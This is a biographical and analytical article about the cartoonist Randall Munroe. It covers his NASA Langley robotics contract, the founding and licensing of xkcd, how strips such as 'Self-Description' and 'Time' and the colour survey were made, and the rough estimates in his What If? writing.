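# Randall Munroe: from NASA Langley robotics to xkcd and What If?

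## Physics, contract work at NASA Langley and the move to full-time cartooning

Randall Munroe (born 1984) is an American cartoonist and science writer. He studied physics, worked on robots at a NASA laboratory in Virginia for most of 2006, and has since made his living from xkcd, a stick-figure comic about science, mathematics, programming and romance. New strips appear every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. He has also written popular science books. The best known grew out of *What If?*, a blog where he gives scientific answers to absurd questions.

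xkcd is a webcomic, meaning that its author publishes it on the web, where anyone can read it free. Many of the first webcomic artists went online in the late 1990s because newspaper syndicates, the agencies that sell strips to papers, had turned them down; several of them tell the story in The Verge's *Webcomics*, an oral history from 2019 to which Munroe also contributed. Polished drawing soon stopped being a condition of entry. The Comics Journal's *The History of Webcomics* credits that change to strips of the early 2000s that their authors assembled from video-game graphics or clip art, such as Ryan North's *Dinosaur Comics*. A man who drew stick figures was not, by 2005, an oddity.

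Almost every xkcd strip also has a title text, an extra line that appears when a reader holds the pointer over the picture. It is an attribute of the image in the page's HTML, and Munroe uses it for a tangential remark, according to *Design of xkcd.com* on the fan-run wiki Explain xkcd. Early versions of Firefox cut the longer ones short, so Munroe told readers on the site's About page to right-click on the image and open its properties to see the rest.

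### Christopher Newport University and Langley

Munroe came to physics through a textbook that his tenth-grade science teacher pointed him to to settle a question about nuclear bombs, according to Joan Tupponce's *A Cartoonist's Mind* (2009), a profile for Richmond Magazine. At Christopher Newport University in Virginia, he hesitated between physics and engineering before choosing physics, and he graduated with a bachelor's degree in 2006. He was one of four physics majors in a graduating class of about 1,000, he said in Physics World's *Once a physicist* (2007). He had trouble keeping to one area and also earned minors in mathematics and computer science. Towards the end of his studies, a professor told him that he needed to specialise and "couldn't have all the candy in the store". Munroe took this to mean that nobody would pay him to move between subjects, making small contributions and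 wisecracks, and at the time he agreed.

He gave a more exact account of his tastes when he returned to the university to lecture in 2012. He said in Math Horizons' *Randall Munroe* (2012) that he had "almost" done mathematics, but got lost in the algebra once he could no longer picture what it described. Physics annoyed him when it came too close to engineering and "the materials are breaking on you", though his first job was at the engineering end of the field.

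The job was at Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia, the NASA site close to his university. He interned there in the summer of 2005 on a virtual-reality project. In his final year he had almost no courses left to take, only a senior project, so he contacted someone he had worked with over the summer and did his thesis on robotics at Langley. During his last semester the thesis turned into a full-time position. In *Warmoth on Webcomics*, he told the comics journalist Brian Warmoth (2007) that the position began in January 2006. He stayed through graduation and most of the summer. He was a contractor, never a permanent NASA employee, and in *Many news things, some overdue*, an October 2006 post on the xkcd blog, he described himself as "working repeated contracts for them". Tupponce writes that he left after about a year, which fits only if the year is counted from the internship.

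The robot he worked on had wheels that let it move in any direction without turning first. It was a test bed for showing off hardware, and Munroe told Warmoth that it had no real research purpose. The group would mount sensors on it and then look for something impressive it could do with them. His job was to make vision libraries (ready-made code for interpreting camera images) work together, and to stop the robot from "slamming into the walls every time we turned it on". Twelve years later, he told an audience at New York Comic Con that he had designed demonstrations for sensors that might one day go on rovers, though robot navigation makes people think of the Curiosity rover on Mars (AIPT, 2019). He said his robot's task was "to explore the floor around our lab".

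The two descriptions agree well, and they are more modest than his publishers' biographies, in which he has a job "building robots". By his own account, the project already existed when he joined it, and his work on it was mostly programming. The software conference Øredev added "3D displays" to the robots in its 2013 speaker biography, presumably because of his virtual-reality internship.

Munroe's best-known exploit at Langley was getting a robot to tow him through the building. The robot was meant to avoid obstacles and keep moving, and it was surprisingly strong. When Munroe found that it could pull him along, he decided to see how far it would go. It took him past puzzled people in other offices and all the way round, for what he called in 2019 the "first circumnavigation of that building by an autonomous chariot system". In an earlier version, which the programmer Simon Willison (2008)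 copied on to his weblog, Munroe lassoed the robot with cat-6 cable, the ordinary cable of office computer networks, and rode behind it through the hallways. He named this as his main achievement at NASA, to explain why he felt out of place on a convention panel about the future of space exploration. The later version leaves out the cable and adds the full circuit of the building. Munroe told both versions for laughs, and he may have exaggerated the circuit a little over the years.

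A lab robot also appeared in the comic in August 2006, when Munroe was still under contract or had just finished. In *Parody week: A Softer World*, which imitates another webcomic, laboratory staff jokingly tell their robot every morning to kill, because they are afraid "to tell it to love". A poster on the wall shows a red three-wheeled machine, but the strip does not identify it as the Langley robot.

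Munroe did not enjoy the work much, and it took him some time to admit it. Before he went to NASA, he would have described his dream job as an interesting project with interesting people and few constraints, which is what he got there. He told Warmoth that he could not imagine anything better, so he concluded that if this job did not satisfy him, nothing would, and that he had to make himself be happy with it. He told Tupponce more bluntly that he was learning as he went along, was not very interested, and had little in common with the middle-aged engineers around him.

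### From graph-paper notebooks to a website

According to the dates Munroe gave Warmoth, his NASA contract began about three months after his first drawings went online. On his About page, however, he writes that he worked on robots "before starting xkcd", and most short biographies give the same order.

Munroe's comics began as drawings in his school and college notebooks, which he also filled with diagrams, fractals, equations and tables of the hypothetical dating compatibility of every pair of people in the classroom. He kept these notebooks separate from his coursework because he was tired of working something out in the margin of an assignment and losing it when he handed the paper in. In his senior year the notebooks were falling apart and he was moving often, so he began scanning pages to save them. He put boxes around the drawings that made a point on their own and called them comics.

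In the article *LiveJournal*, fans at Explain xkcd worked out the dates of Munroe's early posts on that blogging site, mostly from archived pages. He opened an account called "xkcd_drawings" on 30 September 2005 and posted thirteen drawings within twelve minutes. The first was a sketch of a sleeping girl from an eleventh-grade Spanish class. He then posted on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, with occasional lapses, and reached 41 drawings on 5 December. Most had a caption underneath, and none had a title text.

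Munroe was using the name "xkcd" before he started the comic. He chose it late one night as a screen name for AOL, the internet service, because he wanted a short string of letters that would refer only to him. He picked letters that looked good together and could not be confused with others. He would have liked an L, but a lowercase L looks like a capital I. He found that several of his candidates were taken before he settled on this one, which has no meaning and is pronounced as four separate letters. He also made it his web address, and for some time he used the site mainly to store pictures.

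Accounts differ on when the comics moved to xkcd.com. Munroe told Warmoth that it was around October 2005. The wiki Explain xkcd gives 1 January 2006, when he transferred the whole backlog in a single day and added title texts, but its page on the site's design dates his rebuilding of xkcd.com for comics to before 18 October 2005. Perhaps some drawings were there in the autumn and the full archive only from New Year. The transfer scrambled the order, so the numbers on the early strips don't reflect their age. The sleeping girl is number 7, and number 1 is a boy in a barrel. One strip, "Pi Equals", went up twice by mistake. Munroe replaced the duplicate that April, and he confirmed the day from his logs when an editor of the wiki asked him in 2025.

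He also remembered going "on hiatus for the winter" and coming back in the spring of 2006, but the posting dates show a gap of less than four weeks. At the end of January he closed the LiveJournal account in favour of a feed that automatically sent each new strip to subscribers. Posting was also automatic by then, thanks partly to a friend named Derek, and Munroe wrote that with enough strips in the queue, nobody would notice if he went missing for a few weeks. Derek Radtke, a high school friend with whom Munroe had built radio-controlled submarines, later became his business partner and ran the technical side.

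Alexis Ohanian, a founder of the link-voting site reddit, posted one of the drawings there on 1 October 2005, the day after the first batch went up. Links from Boing Boing, then one of the most widely read blogs, brought more readers. Munroe recalled in The Verge's history that he got a message from someone who had passed the comic to a man who ran Boing Boing. Munroe's site was then running on an obsolete Pentium 1 PC at his mother's house, and he had to quickly find hosting that could handle more than ten visitors at once. He told The Verge this happened in 2006, but he had told Warmoth in 2007 that only 20 or 30 drawings were up when the link appeared. That count would date the link to between mid-October and mid-November 2005, since he posted three drawings a week after the first thirteen. The earlier recollection is probably more accurate.

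After that, the strips spread from blog to blog. In *Comic Monday*, a post on Discover magazine's site, the physicist JoAnne Hewett shared one by "a physicist working at NASA Langley". She had found it through a colleague's blog, which had linked to it from another blog, and she guessed that her readers had already seen it five times. One of the first strips to spread this way was "Pi Equals", in which the digits of pi contain a cry for help from whoever built the universe. Munroe got 30 or 40 strips from his old notebooks, and then had to draw new ones. Traffic tapered off after the Boing Boing link, but in the spring of 2006 it began what he called an exponential climb.

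### A free comic and a paid T-shirt

Munroe encouraged the copying. He published xkcd under a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that gives the public advance permission to reuse a work. Munroe wrote on the xkcd blog that the novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow first convinced him to do it. The version he chose, Attribution-NonCommercial 2.5, lets anyone copy and reuse the drawings if they name the source and do not do it for money. On the page headed *Creative Commons License*, he went further than the licence required. He accepted occasional reprints in books and newsletters, and he allowed hotlinking, in which another website displays an image directly from xkcd's server. Many site owners forbade hotlinking because they paid for the traffic, but Munroe asked only for a link back.

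Under the licence, every borrowed strip advertised xkcd, while the non-commercial clause meant that only Munroe could sell xkcd merchandise without asking permission. "That's how it spread," he told Tupponce, estimating that tens of thousands of websites had xkcd strips embedded in them. He had made the commercial case as early as 2006, in a Red Hat Magazine interview excerpted in Creative Commons' *Romance sarcasm math and language* (2006). He said the licence serves both businessmen who want money and "kids who want free stuff," though people imagine the two groups on opposite sides and overlook this. He argued that an artist who had built up a large following could earn money from T-shirts, other merchandise and speaking engagements.

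Other cartoonists had used this model before him. Jeph Jacques, who draws *Questionable Content*, told The Verge that Rich Stevens of *Diesel Sweeties* was the first to find a reliable way to make money from a free comic, and that funny T-shirts paid for all their strips through most of the early 2000s. Ryan North made five or six dollars on each shirt and needed to sell three a day to live as a graduate student.

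Munroe began selling shirts while he was still at Langley, and by his account they soon earned him more than NASA did. One had a heart made of zeros and ones that spelled "I love you" in binary. Another showed a result from COBE, the satellite that measured the afterglow of the Big Bang. When two of the scientists behind it won the Nobel Prize in October 2006, he sent each a shirt. During the main shipping week that autumn, he worked sixteen hours a day on orders with help from friends, and stock filled his apartment. At about the same time, he told Red Hat Magazine that he spent much of his time packing T-shirts, his primary income, and that he was "still sort of transitioning" to working on the comic full-time.

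### How the NASA job ended

Munroe has explained the end of the contract several times, and the explanations do not quite match. In the earliest, a blog post from October 2006, he wrote that NASA no longer had the money to take him on for another contract, so he was "done there for now". He did not mind, because T-shirt orders had become so heavy that, with the e-mail and drawing as well, he could no longer have fitted in a full-time job. He was a full-time cartoonist "for the moment".

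Four months later, in the Physics World interview, Munroe did not mention the shortage of money and described leaving as his own choice. He said one of his contracts expired just as the shirts began to sell, "so I decided not to seek another contract". In July 2007 he spoke to Warmoth about the time "when I left to do comics". The biographies published with his books also use the word "left". The one on Google Play reads that in 2006 "he left NASA to draw comics on the internet full-time", and the Library Speakers Consortium used nearly the same words to announce a talk on his book *What If? 2*. Munroe joked about this at New York Comic Con in 2019. He said people always mention the NASA stint in his biography, though it was short, and "at some point, they did not renew my contract". He told the chariot story, claimed not to know why the contract wasn't renewed, and added that they had offered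 to find him something else to work on.

All the detailed accounts agree that a fixed-term contract ended in 2006 and that no other followed. Those from 2006 and 2007 also agree that T-shirts were by then bringing in enough to live on. Munroe was not dismissed and did not quit mid-contract, but it remains unclear who made the decision. His blog post deserves the most weight on the funding, since he wrote it within weeks and had no evident reason to make himself look less in demand than he was. The offer of other work appears only in the talk, thirteen years later and in the middle of a comic routine, but it is compatible with the post, since a laboratory can run out of funds for one project and still have other jobs to fill. If both are true, NASA ended the robot work and Munroe declined to look for more, a decision that "left" describes fairly.

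The provisional arrangement lasted, and by July 2007 xkcd was supporting both Munroe, who had just moved from Virginia to Massachusetts, and the friend who looked after its servers and much of its shop. In May 2008 Munroe told The New York Times that the site had 500,000 unique visitors a day, in an article quoted at length in the blog post *New York Times discovers xkcd* (Cujo359, 2008). By late 2009 he was claiming close to a million. The shop was taking about 100 orders a day before his first book came out in September 2009, and 1,000 a day afterward. Munroe did the drawing himself and handed over most of the other work. He told Christopher Newport University's alumni magazine in 2012 that his partner had realized anything with a deadline was "not going to get done if I have to do it".

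## How the comics and charts on xkcd are made

A very simple xkcd strip took Munroe two or three hours in 2012, he told Math Horizons, even when he already knew the joke and the script. If he still had to work on the wording, he allowed four. He wrote out all the dialogue by hand, first in pencil to check the placement and then again. He scanned the result and processed it on a computer at 10 or 15 times the resolution that readers see online. By 2014 he was drawing on a Cintiq, a screen that takes a pen, and using a laptop for programming.

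Munroe draws better than his stick figures suggest. The interviewer in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* (2019) pointed out that the spaceships, animals and houses around them are carefully drawn. Munroe replied that every physics professor would benefit from a weekend drawing course, or at least from learning to draw a cube in perspective.

### "Self-Description"

The 2010 strip "Self-Description" has no figures or dialogue, only three charts of the black ink in the strip itself. The first panel is a pie chart of how much of the whole image is black. The second is a bar chart of the amount of black in each panel. The third plots where the black ink lies, so it is a small copy of the whole strip, with a smaller copy inside it, and so on. Shading more of the pie adds ink to the first panel, which raises a bar in the second, alters the copy in the third, and changes the total that the pie is meant to show.

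Munroe made the comic with Photoshop, a calculator and a big sheet of paper. People tended to assume he had written a program, as several readers did to reproduce it. He drew the outlines, added the captions, filled in the charts by eye and had Photoshop count the pixels. From the counts he worked out the proper angle for the pie and heights for the bars, and he made the third panel by shrinking a copy of the image. These corrections changed the amount of ink, so he counted again. After 10 or 12 rounds, the picture stopped changing by more than a pixel. The job took about five hours, and he thought learning to write the code would have taken longer.

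A simplified model, with one chart instead of three, shows why the drawing settles. Suppose that captions and frames cover 6% of the image with ink that never changes, and that a pie chart covers another 10%. Munroe shades the pie in proportion to *f*, the fraction of the whole image that is black. The shading adds 0.10*f* to the total, so the chart is accurate only when

*f* = 0.06 + 0.10*f*

To find that value, put any guess for *f* into the right-hand side and use the answer as the next guess:

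| Round | Starting with no ink | Starting with all black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.0666 | 0.0676 |
| 4 | 0.06666 | 0.06676 |

Both columns approach 0.0667, which is 0.06 divided by 0.90. An error in *f* changes the ink in the pie by only a tenth as much, so each round removes nine-tenths of the error. Without the fixed ink, the equation would be *f* = 0.10*f*, and the only solution would be a blank page. Munroe ran into this problem when choosing his charts, because some combinations, such as two graphs that refer only to each other, are accurate when both are empty. He settled on these three because each would keep a reasonable amount of ink.

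Math Horizons asked whether a larger pie might belong to a second stable version. Munroe said no. Even if you colour in the entire pie, the image is still mostly white, so the first recalculation brings you close to the finished comic. He conceded that the bar chart's scale was arbitrary, but once two of the bars are set, they constrain the third.

This is a good argument, but to prove it, he would have to show that each round of redrawing brings any two different versions closer together. That would rule out two stable versions, because redrawing would change neither of them. In the model, the gap shrinks tenfold every time, so there can be only one stable version. The real comic very probably behaves the same way for a given set of outlines and a given scale, since the charts fill only a small part of the picture. Munroe thought someone could find the solution by algebra, but that it might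 be hard.

### The tic-tac-toe map

Munroe first tried to map tic-tac-toe in an eleventh-grade English class. When he came back to the idea for xkcd, he calculated that a full tree of possible moves would need a sheet of paper bigger than his dining table. His map fits on a page partly because it gives the reader one best move for each position and branches only where the opponent has a choice. If the reader plays X and goes first, the opponent has at most eight replies, then six, four and two. That makes at most 384 lines of play, compared with the 362,880 orders in which two players can fill the nine squares.

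The layout of Munroe's tic-tac-toe map also saves space. The map for X is a large grid with X's opening move drawn big in the upper-left square. Each of the other eight squares contains a smaller grid showing the board after O has played in that square, with X's best answer drawn large. To follow a game, the reader finds the square where O went, looks only at the grid inside it, and repeats. Munroe put boxes around finished games only, because boxing every position would have created nested boxes whose margins used up the page.

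In his tic-tac-toe chart, Munroe opened in the corner, though he had long believed the centre was best. Any opening leads to a draw if both sides play well, and he wanted forced wins that an opponent is least likely to see coming. He drew about a fifth or a sixth of the chart by hand, which took some 12 hours and left him with a callus. Then he mirrored and flipped that part on the computer to make the rest.

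Munroe attributes work like this to having "the patience to do the thing that no one would think of", as he told *Math Horizons* when discussing "Movie Narrative Charts". In his view, readers think he knows more than he does because they assume he used the most expert method available. In the chart, lines represent the characters of *The Lord of the Rings* and other films, and run together when the characters meet. People who see it suggest programs that could parse the script and work out who is near whom. Munroe drew it by hand in a couple of days, mostly from memory, and checked a fact on Wikipedia once or twice.

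His 2011 chart of amounts of money, from small purchases to the world's wealth, is even better evidence for the claim. He told the journalist Megan Garber, in an interview excerpted in The Dish's *A Cartoonist Who Hits The Books*, that he spent about a month and a half of sixteen-hour days researching it. He used easily ten times as many journal articles and other sources for it as for any one piece of work in his physics degree. The tic-tac-toe map fits the claim less well because, although anyone with 12 free hours could have copied out the boards, Munroe had to invent the nested layout first.

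In "NP-Complete", a customer asks a waiter for appetizers costing exactly $15.05. Munroe wrote a program to make sure that the puzzle had only the solution he intended, but it failed to find another very simple one, seven orders of mixed fruit at $2.15 each, because he did not know how Perl compares decimal numbers. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so a sum can differ slightly from the right total and fail a test for equality. Few readers noticed the mistake, but it still bothered him in 2012.

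### "Time"

The xkcd comic "Time", which later won a Hugo Award, began at midnight on 25 March 2013 as a single picture of two people sitting on a beach. Half an hour later, a slightly different picture replaced it. The updates became hourly on 30 March and continued until 26 July. After it ended, Munroe wrote in the xkcd blog post *1190* (2013) that the comic had 3,099 panels.

For a long time the pair just built a sandcastle, and many readers stopped following the comic. The pair then noticed that the sea was rising and set out to learn why. The story takes place some 11,000 years from now on the floor of the Mediterranean, which has lost its link to the Atlantic and largely dried up, as it did millions of years ago. The ocean is about to flood back in, and the two have to run home to warn their people. Munroe never explained this while the comic was running, so readers worked it out from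 plants, animals, coastlines and stars, and shared their findings in an enormous forum thread that developed its own vocabulary and songs.

Munroe wrote the whole story of "Time" before he drew any frames, and he had almost 1,000 panels ready when he posted the first one. That left about 2,100 to draw in four months, or 17 a day. He also kept publishing ordinary strips, as The A.V. Club's *Two weeks later, that XKCD comic is still telling an ongoing story* noted when "Time" was nearing 500 frames. At the rate he was releasing panels, he would have used up the ones drawn in advance by early May. Some later panels took him more than an hour each, and he spent the final months "doing practically nothing but drawing".

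This work supports the claim about patience better than any of his others, but he also needed a lot of specialist help. He talked to biologists and botanists, read research papers, and had a linguist's help with the language that the people in the mountains speak. The astronomer Phil Plait recalled on Syfy's site that Munroe, already deep in the drawing, wrote to him in June for advice on the night sky. Stars drift and the Earth's axis wobbles, so the sky will look different in 11,000 years. Munroe told Wired that he had used several astronomy programs "with a lot of hand correction and tweaking". The user vikingpower quoted the interview on Slashdot in *Creator of xkcd Reveals Secret Back-story*. Munroe left out the bright star Antares because Plait had told him it might have exploded by then.

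### The colour survey

For his 2010 colour survey, Munroe asked his readers to name colours on a web page that a friend programmed for him. The page showed visitors one colour after another, and they typed a name for each. In May 2010, Munroe reported on the xkcd blog that they had named over five million colours in 222,500 sessions. People who give the number of participants as more than 200,000 are counting sessions, and one person can have several. In *XKCD Colors*, Hussell (2010) put the totals at roughly 150,000 people and 3.4 million answers. Hussell may have left out a supplementary survey that Munroe ran on part of the colour range, since its 1.5 million answers are about equal to the difference between the two totals for answers.

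A screen mixes each colour from red, green and blue, so three numbers can describe a colour as a point inside a cube. For each colour name, Munroe wanted to find the point where people had used it most often. He first tried averaging all the points people had given that name, but decided this was conceptually flawed. (If people apply "teal" to a lopsided region, for instance, the average can fall away from the point where they use the name most.) Checking every possible centre was too slow, and he gave up on a standard statistical method for estimating density because "math is hard". He settled on stochastic hill-climbing, in which a program takes random steps and keeps those that lead to a higher concentration of answers. He ran it many times and averaged the results.

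Munroe also filtered out people who seemed to be joking, such as those who gave too many names that nobody else used or gave the same answer to very different hues. One visitor, probably a script, had given 2,400 colours the same racial slur. In the remaining answers, men and women mostly agreed, though "dusty teal" was disproportionately popular with women and the misspelling "baige" with men. Munroe acknowledged that the colours people had just seen influenced their next answers, and that the same RGB values look different on different monitors. But typical screens suited his purpose, because he wanted names for colours as they appear on them.

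Munroe says the resulting table has 954 colours, but the text file he linked to contains only 949, according to *xkcd* in Polychrome, a colour package for the programming language R. The list includes misspellings such as "liliac" and "perrywinkle", but programmers adopted it anyway. In Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs, users can specify colours such as "xkcd:sky blue" or "xkcd:eggshell", according to Matplotlib's *Specifying Colors*. The copy of Matplotlib's documentation distributed by Debian explains that the prefix is necessary because 95 of the 148 standard web colour names also appear in the survey, and only black, white and cyan have the same values in both. The survey's "blue", for example, is slightly darker than the standard pure blue and has a little green in it.

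Munroe posted the anonymised raw data for anyone to analyse. He refused to sell a poster of the results because it seemed wrong to profit from so much volunteer work.

### The radiation chart

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. News reports described radiation as multiples of the normal level or percentages over the legal limit, which Munroe found confusing. His friend Ellen, a student at Reed College and a senior operator of its research reactor, had been answering questions about doses almost constantly. She suggested a chart, and Munroe made one with her help and published it on the xkcd blog on 19 March.

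Munroe's radiation chart gives doses in sieverts, a unit that accounts for how strongly each type of radiation affects the body. A fatal dose is tens of millions of times larger than the dose from eating a banana, so Munroe used coloured squares on four scales. According to Explain xkcd, a blue square is 0.05 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert), a green one 20 microsieverts, a red one 10 millisieverts (thousandths) and a yellow one a full sievert. One green square equals 400 blue ones, and a reader can get from a banana to a lethal dose by changing scale three times.

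Munroe wrote in his introduction to the radiation chart that he was "not an expert in radiation" and was sure it contained a lot of mistakes. When people asked to translate or reprint it, he put it in the public domain, so unlike his strips, it can be used commercially. He asked them, but did not legally require them, to keep a clear statement that the author was not an expert and that anyone near Fukushima should follow the local health authorities.

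The press took up the chart within days. Durrani's *Fall-out from the Japan quake* (2011) reproduced it in Physics World on 22 March as a sober attempt to quantify "the real risks from the plant". The article introduced Munroe as a physics graduate and did not repeat the disclaimer. George Monbiot, a British environmental columnist, announced in The Guardian that Fukushima had turned him into a supporter of nuclear power and sent his readers to the chart "for a clearer view", in a passage that Massie quoted in The Spectator. Both used the chart for more than Munroe had intended. He explained on the xkcd blog that April that it "wasn't a guide to what was happening at Fukushima", because neither he nor Ellen had hard data on that.

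In the same post he corrected the dose for a mammogram from 3 millisieverts to 0.4, citing a paper. A reader had given him the lower figure in the comments on the original chart, worried that the higher one would discourage women from having the examination. A medical physicist had also objected there that Munroe was comparing doses to one part of the body with doses to the whole body. Specialists make the two comparable by multiplying the dose to an organ by a factor for its sensitivity. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses 0.12 for breast tissue, which turns 3 millisieverts into 0.36. Munroe therefore probably made the mistake the physicist described, and more hours of work would not have revealed it to someone who did not know the distinction.

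Other readers criticised him for showing short exposures alongside long ones. He answered that he had given up some precision for simplicity, and that duration matters mainly at high doses. The revised version introduced a thousandfold error by listing an extra dose in Tokyo as 40 millisieverts instead of 40 microsieverts, which readers pointed out in the comments. One of them also mentioned that an enlarged copy of the chart hung in the department that assesses doses and shielding at Sellafield, the British nuclear site.

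## The books, from xkcd: volume 0 to What If? 2

*xkcd: volume 0* came out in September 2009. It has more than 150 of the first 600 comics, with new doodles and notes in the margins. Although the book consisted mostly of strips that were free on Munroe's website, he had sold out a printing of 10,000 copies by the time he drew the radiation chart. Explain xkcd gives the release date as August 2010, but Munroe announced the book on the xkcd blog on 10 September 2009 and had it in his shop the following week. He chose the strips and laid out the pages himself. Many of the early strips no longer existed in a resolution good enough for print, partly because a thief had taken his laptop in 2007, so he rescanned the paper drawings.

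Munroe had turned down several established publishers, according to a Los Angeles Times article quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog. He went to Breadpig, a small company owned by Alexis Ohanian, the reddit founder who had posted one of the first xkcd drawings on reddit. Breadpig sold novelties such as refrigerator magnets and had never published a book. "We never made any projection," Ohanian told The New York Times, in a passage quoted in Cambridge University Press' *xkcd Goes to Print* (2009). Ten thousand copies seemed to him like a good print run.

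Munroe explained the choice to ComicsAlliance (2009). In the book trade, an author has to persuade a publisher, and then somebody has to persuade the distributors and get the book a good place on the shelves. He had heard "horrifying stories" about this process. Of selling the book through his own site, he said, "Even if we have half the sales, we're making five times the commission." That would be two and a half times the income, though he did not say what royalty he was comparing it with. He was as relaxed about copying as he had been with the comic, and was willing to let readers photocopy the book, bind it and give it away (Creative Commons, 2009).

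Tupponce reported that the book sold 5,469 copies in its first week and that the first printing had sold out by the end of the year. Munroe's posts from that autumn fit these figures. In one, collected with *Signed Book Timeline* on the xkcd blog, he wrote that he was about to order a second printing. He had offered signed copies to anyone who ordered in the first 24 hours, and so many people did that he had to raise the price to limit orders to the number he could sign.

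The sales also helped a charity, Room to Read, but accounts differ on what paid for the school it built in Laos. The Los Angeles Times reported that book sales paid for the $32,000 school. Tupponce wrote that the $32,000 came from tickets and auctions on the book tour, and that Breadpig's share of the sales added more than $20,000. Munroe thanked "everyone who made it to the events" for raising enough to build the school, so Tupponce is probably right. The school, in Salavan Province, was nearly finished by December 2009. Munroe had wanted to call it the xkcd school because the name would confuse children learning English phonetics. He wrote on the blog that he had settled for a plaque describing it as "a gift from the readers of XKCD".

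The page numbers of *xkcd: volume 0* are a puzzle, written in a system computer scientists call skew binary. They start 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 20, 100. Whenever a number contains a 2, the next page resets that 2 to zero and adds one to the digit on its left. From right to left, the places are worth 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one more than twice the place before it. Page 120 is therefore 7 + (2 × 3) = 13.

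Munroe also hid a cipher in the margins, mostly in red. Readers on the xkcd forum solved it together, using brute force for at least one step. The answer was a date, a time and coordinates in Golden Gate Park, San Francisco. About 100 people turned up there on 26 June 2010, and Munroe gave them a supplement to the book called "service pack 1".

### The What If? blog and rough estimates

A month after the first book came out, Munroe recommended a much older one to his readers, *Physics for Entertainment* by the Russian science writer Yakov Perelman. It consists of a few hundred short questions, each chosen to illustrate an idea in basic physics. At one point Perelman proposes to analyse a fairy tale "from a physics standpoint", and Munroe called him "a man after my own heart".

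One of the two origins Munroe has given for *What If?* is a weekend class on energy that he taught to high school students at MIT. The class was dry until he brought in examples from *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and then the students wanted to do problems for the rest of the session. *Randall Munroe loves physics, and loves explaining stuff* (Physics Today, 2015) reprinted the course description, which offered "fast answers to real-world physics questions" with basic mathematics, scratch paper and Google's calculator.

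Munroe told the other origin story in TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022). Readers of xkcd e-mailed him questions that they thought too unimportant for a real scientist. Researching one could take him six hours and leave him with a hundred browser tabs open, and it seemed a waste to him to send all that to one person. The two stories are compatible, since he wrote a few answers after the class and launched the What If? blog only some years later, in July 2012. NPR (2012) announced that a new answer would appear every Tuesday.

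Many of the answers depend on order-of-magnitude estimates, rough calculations from a few known quantities that are meant to be right to within a factor of about ten. Physicists also call them Fermi estimates, after Enrico Fermi, who was good at them. Munroe's example in the TED interview was a question from *What If? 2*: has humanity produced enough paint to cover all the land on Earth? He began by supposing that everybody has two rooms to paint, with about 50 square metres of surface in each. For 8 billion people, that makes

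8 × 10⁹ people × 100 m² = 8 × 10¹¹ m²

The land area of the Earth is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, nearly 200 times his first estimate, so there seems to be too little paint to cover it. Munroe then made a second estimate from the amount of paint it takes to do a house and got a similar result. Finally, he used a report on the paint industry to estimate total production, which was enough to cover roughly the United States or Canada, about 10¹³ square metres. His first guess was too low by a factor of about 12. That error is a little larger than expected from the method, but it would have had to be a factor of nearly 200 to change the answer.

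Munroe says this works because mistakes tend to cancel, with some guesses too high and others too low, but this is only partly true. If you multiply four guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. That is much better than the factor of sixteen you would get if all four were wrong in the same direction, when nothing cancels. The two-room estimate leaves out cars, the outsides of buildings and all the paint used by people now dead, and each omission lowers it. The second and third calculations were worth doing for that reason.

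Munroe wanted to work out how much space Google would need if it kept its data on punch cards, so he had to estimate how much data it had. He tried to estimate this from the global market for hard drives, the number and size of Google's data centres, and the power they use. He could not check the result because Google does not publish the figure. Google responded by sending him some punch cards, which he and some friends decoded to read "No comment".

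### The baseball at 90% of the speed of light

The blog's first question came from Ellen McManis, who asked what would happen if you tried to hit a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. Munroe's answer, *Relativistic Baseball*, uses almost no numbers, but the ball's energy is easy to calculate and explains most of what follows.

A baseball has a mass *m* of about 0.145 kilograms. Near the speed of light, *c*, the school formula for kinetic energy, ½*mv*², no longer holds. The correct one uses the Lorentz factor, γ, which is close to 1 at everyday speeds and grows without limit as an object approaches the speed of light. At 90%, it is

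γ = 1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.29

and the kinetic energy is

(γ − 1)*mc*² = 1.29 × 0.145 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ joules

A megaton of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the ball carries the energy of 4 megatons. The school formula would give less than a third of that. The ball covers the 18.4 metres to home plate in about 68 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light takes 61, so the batter could see the ball leave the pitcher's hand only about 7 nanoseconds before it arrived.

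On the way, the ball runs into roughly 90 grams of air, nearly two-thirds of its own mass. An ordinary pitch pushes this air aside, but in Munroe's account the molecules in front of this ball have no time to move, so they hit it hard enough for their atoms to fuse with atoms in its surface. Each collision gives off gamma rays and debris, which tear the electrons from the surrounding air and turn it into a growing bubble of plasma. The fusion barely slows the ball but eats away its surface, and by the time the ball reaches the plate it is a bullet-shaped cloud of plasma. X-rays hit the batter first, and the debris follows a few nanoseconds later. The cloud then carries the batter, the plate and the catcher backward through the backstop "as they disintegrate". In his scenario, the blast levels everything within about a mile and leaves a crater where the diamond was. Munroe concludes from the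 rules of Major League Baseball that the batter was hit by the pitch and may go to first base.

Munroe's account of the fusion turned out to be mostly wrong. Hans Rinderknecht, a physicist at MIT, simulated the pitch on his laboratory's computers and wrote to Munroe, who reported the result in a footnote to the book version, *Could You Hit a Baseball Pitched Near the Speed of Light?* (2014). Early in the flight, most of the air molecules are moving too fast to fuse. They pass right through the ball and heat it more slowly and evenly than Munroe had described. This is plausible because, from the ball's point of view, each proton or neutron in the air arrives with about 1.2 billion electronvolts, about 150 times the energy that typically binds it into a nucleus. A direct hit is therefore more likely to break a nucleus apart than to cause fusion.

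Munroe's figure of a mile also looks too small. The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, flattened most of what stood within a mile of it. Blast distances grow with the cube root of the energy, and the ball's 4 megatons is about 270 times as much, so its blast should reach more than six times as far if all the energy goes into it. Some of the energy would escape as radiation or carry on past the plate. Even if the true distance is six miles, Munroe's figure is right to within a factor of ten.

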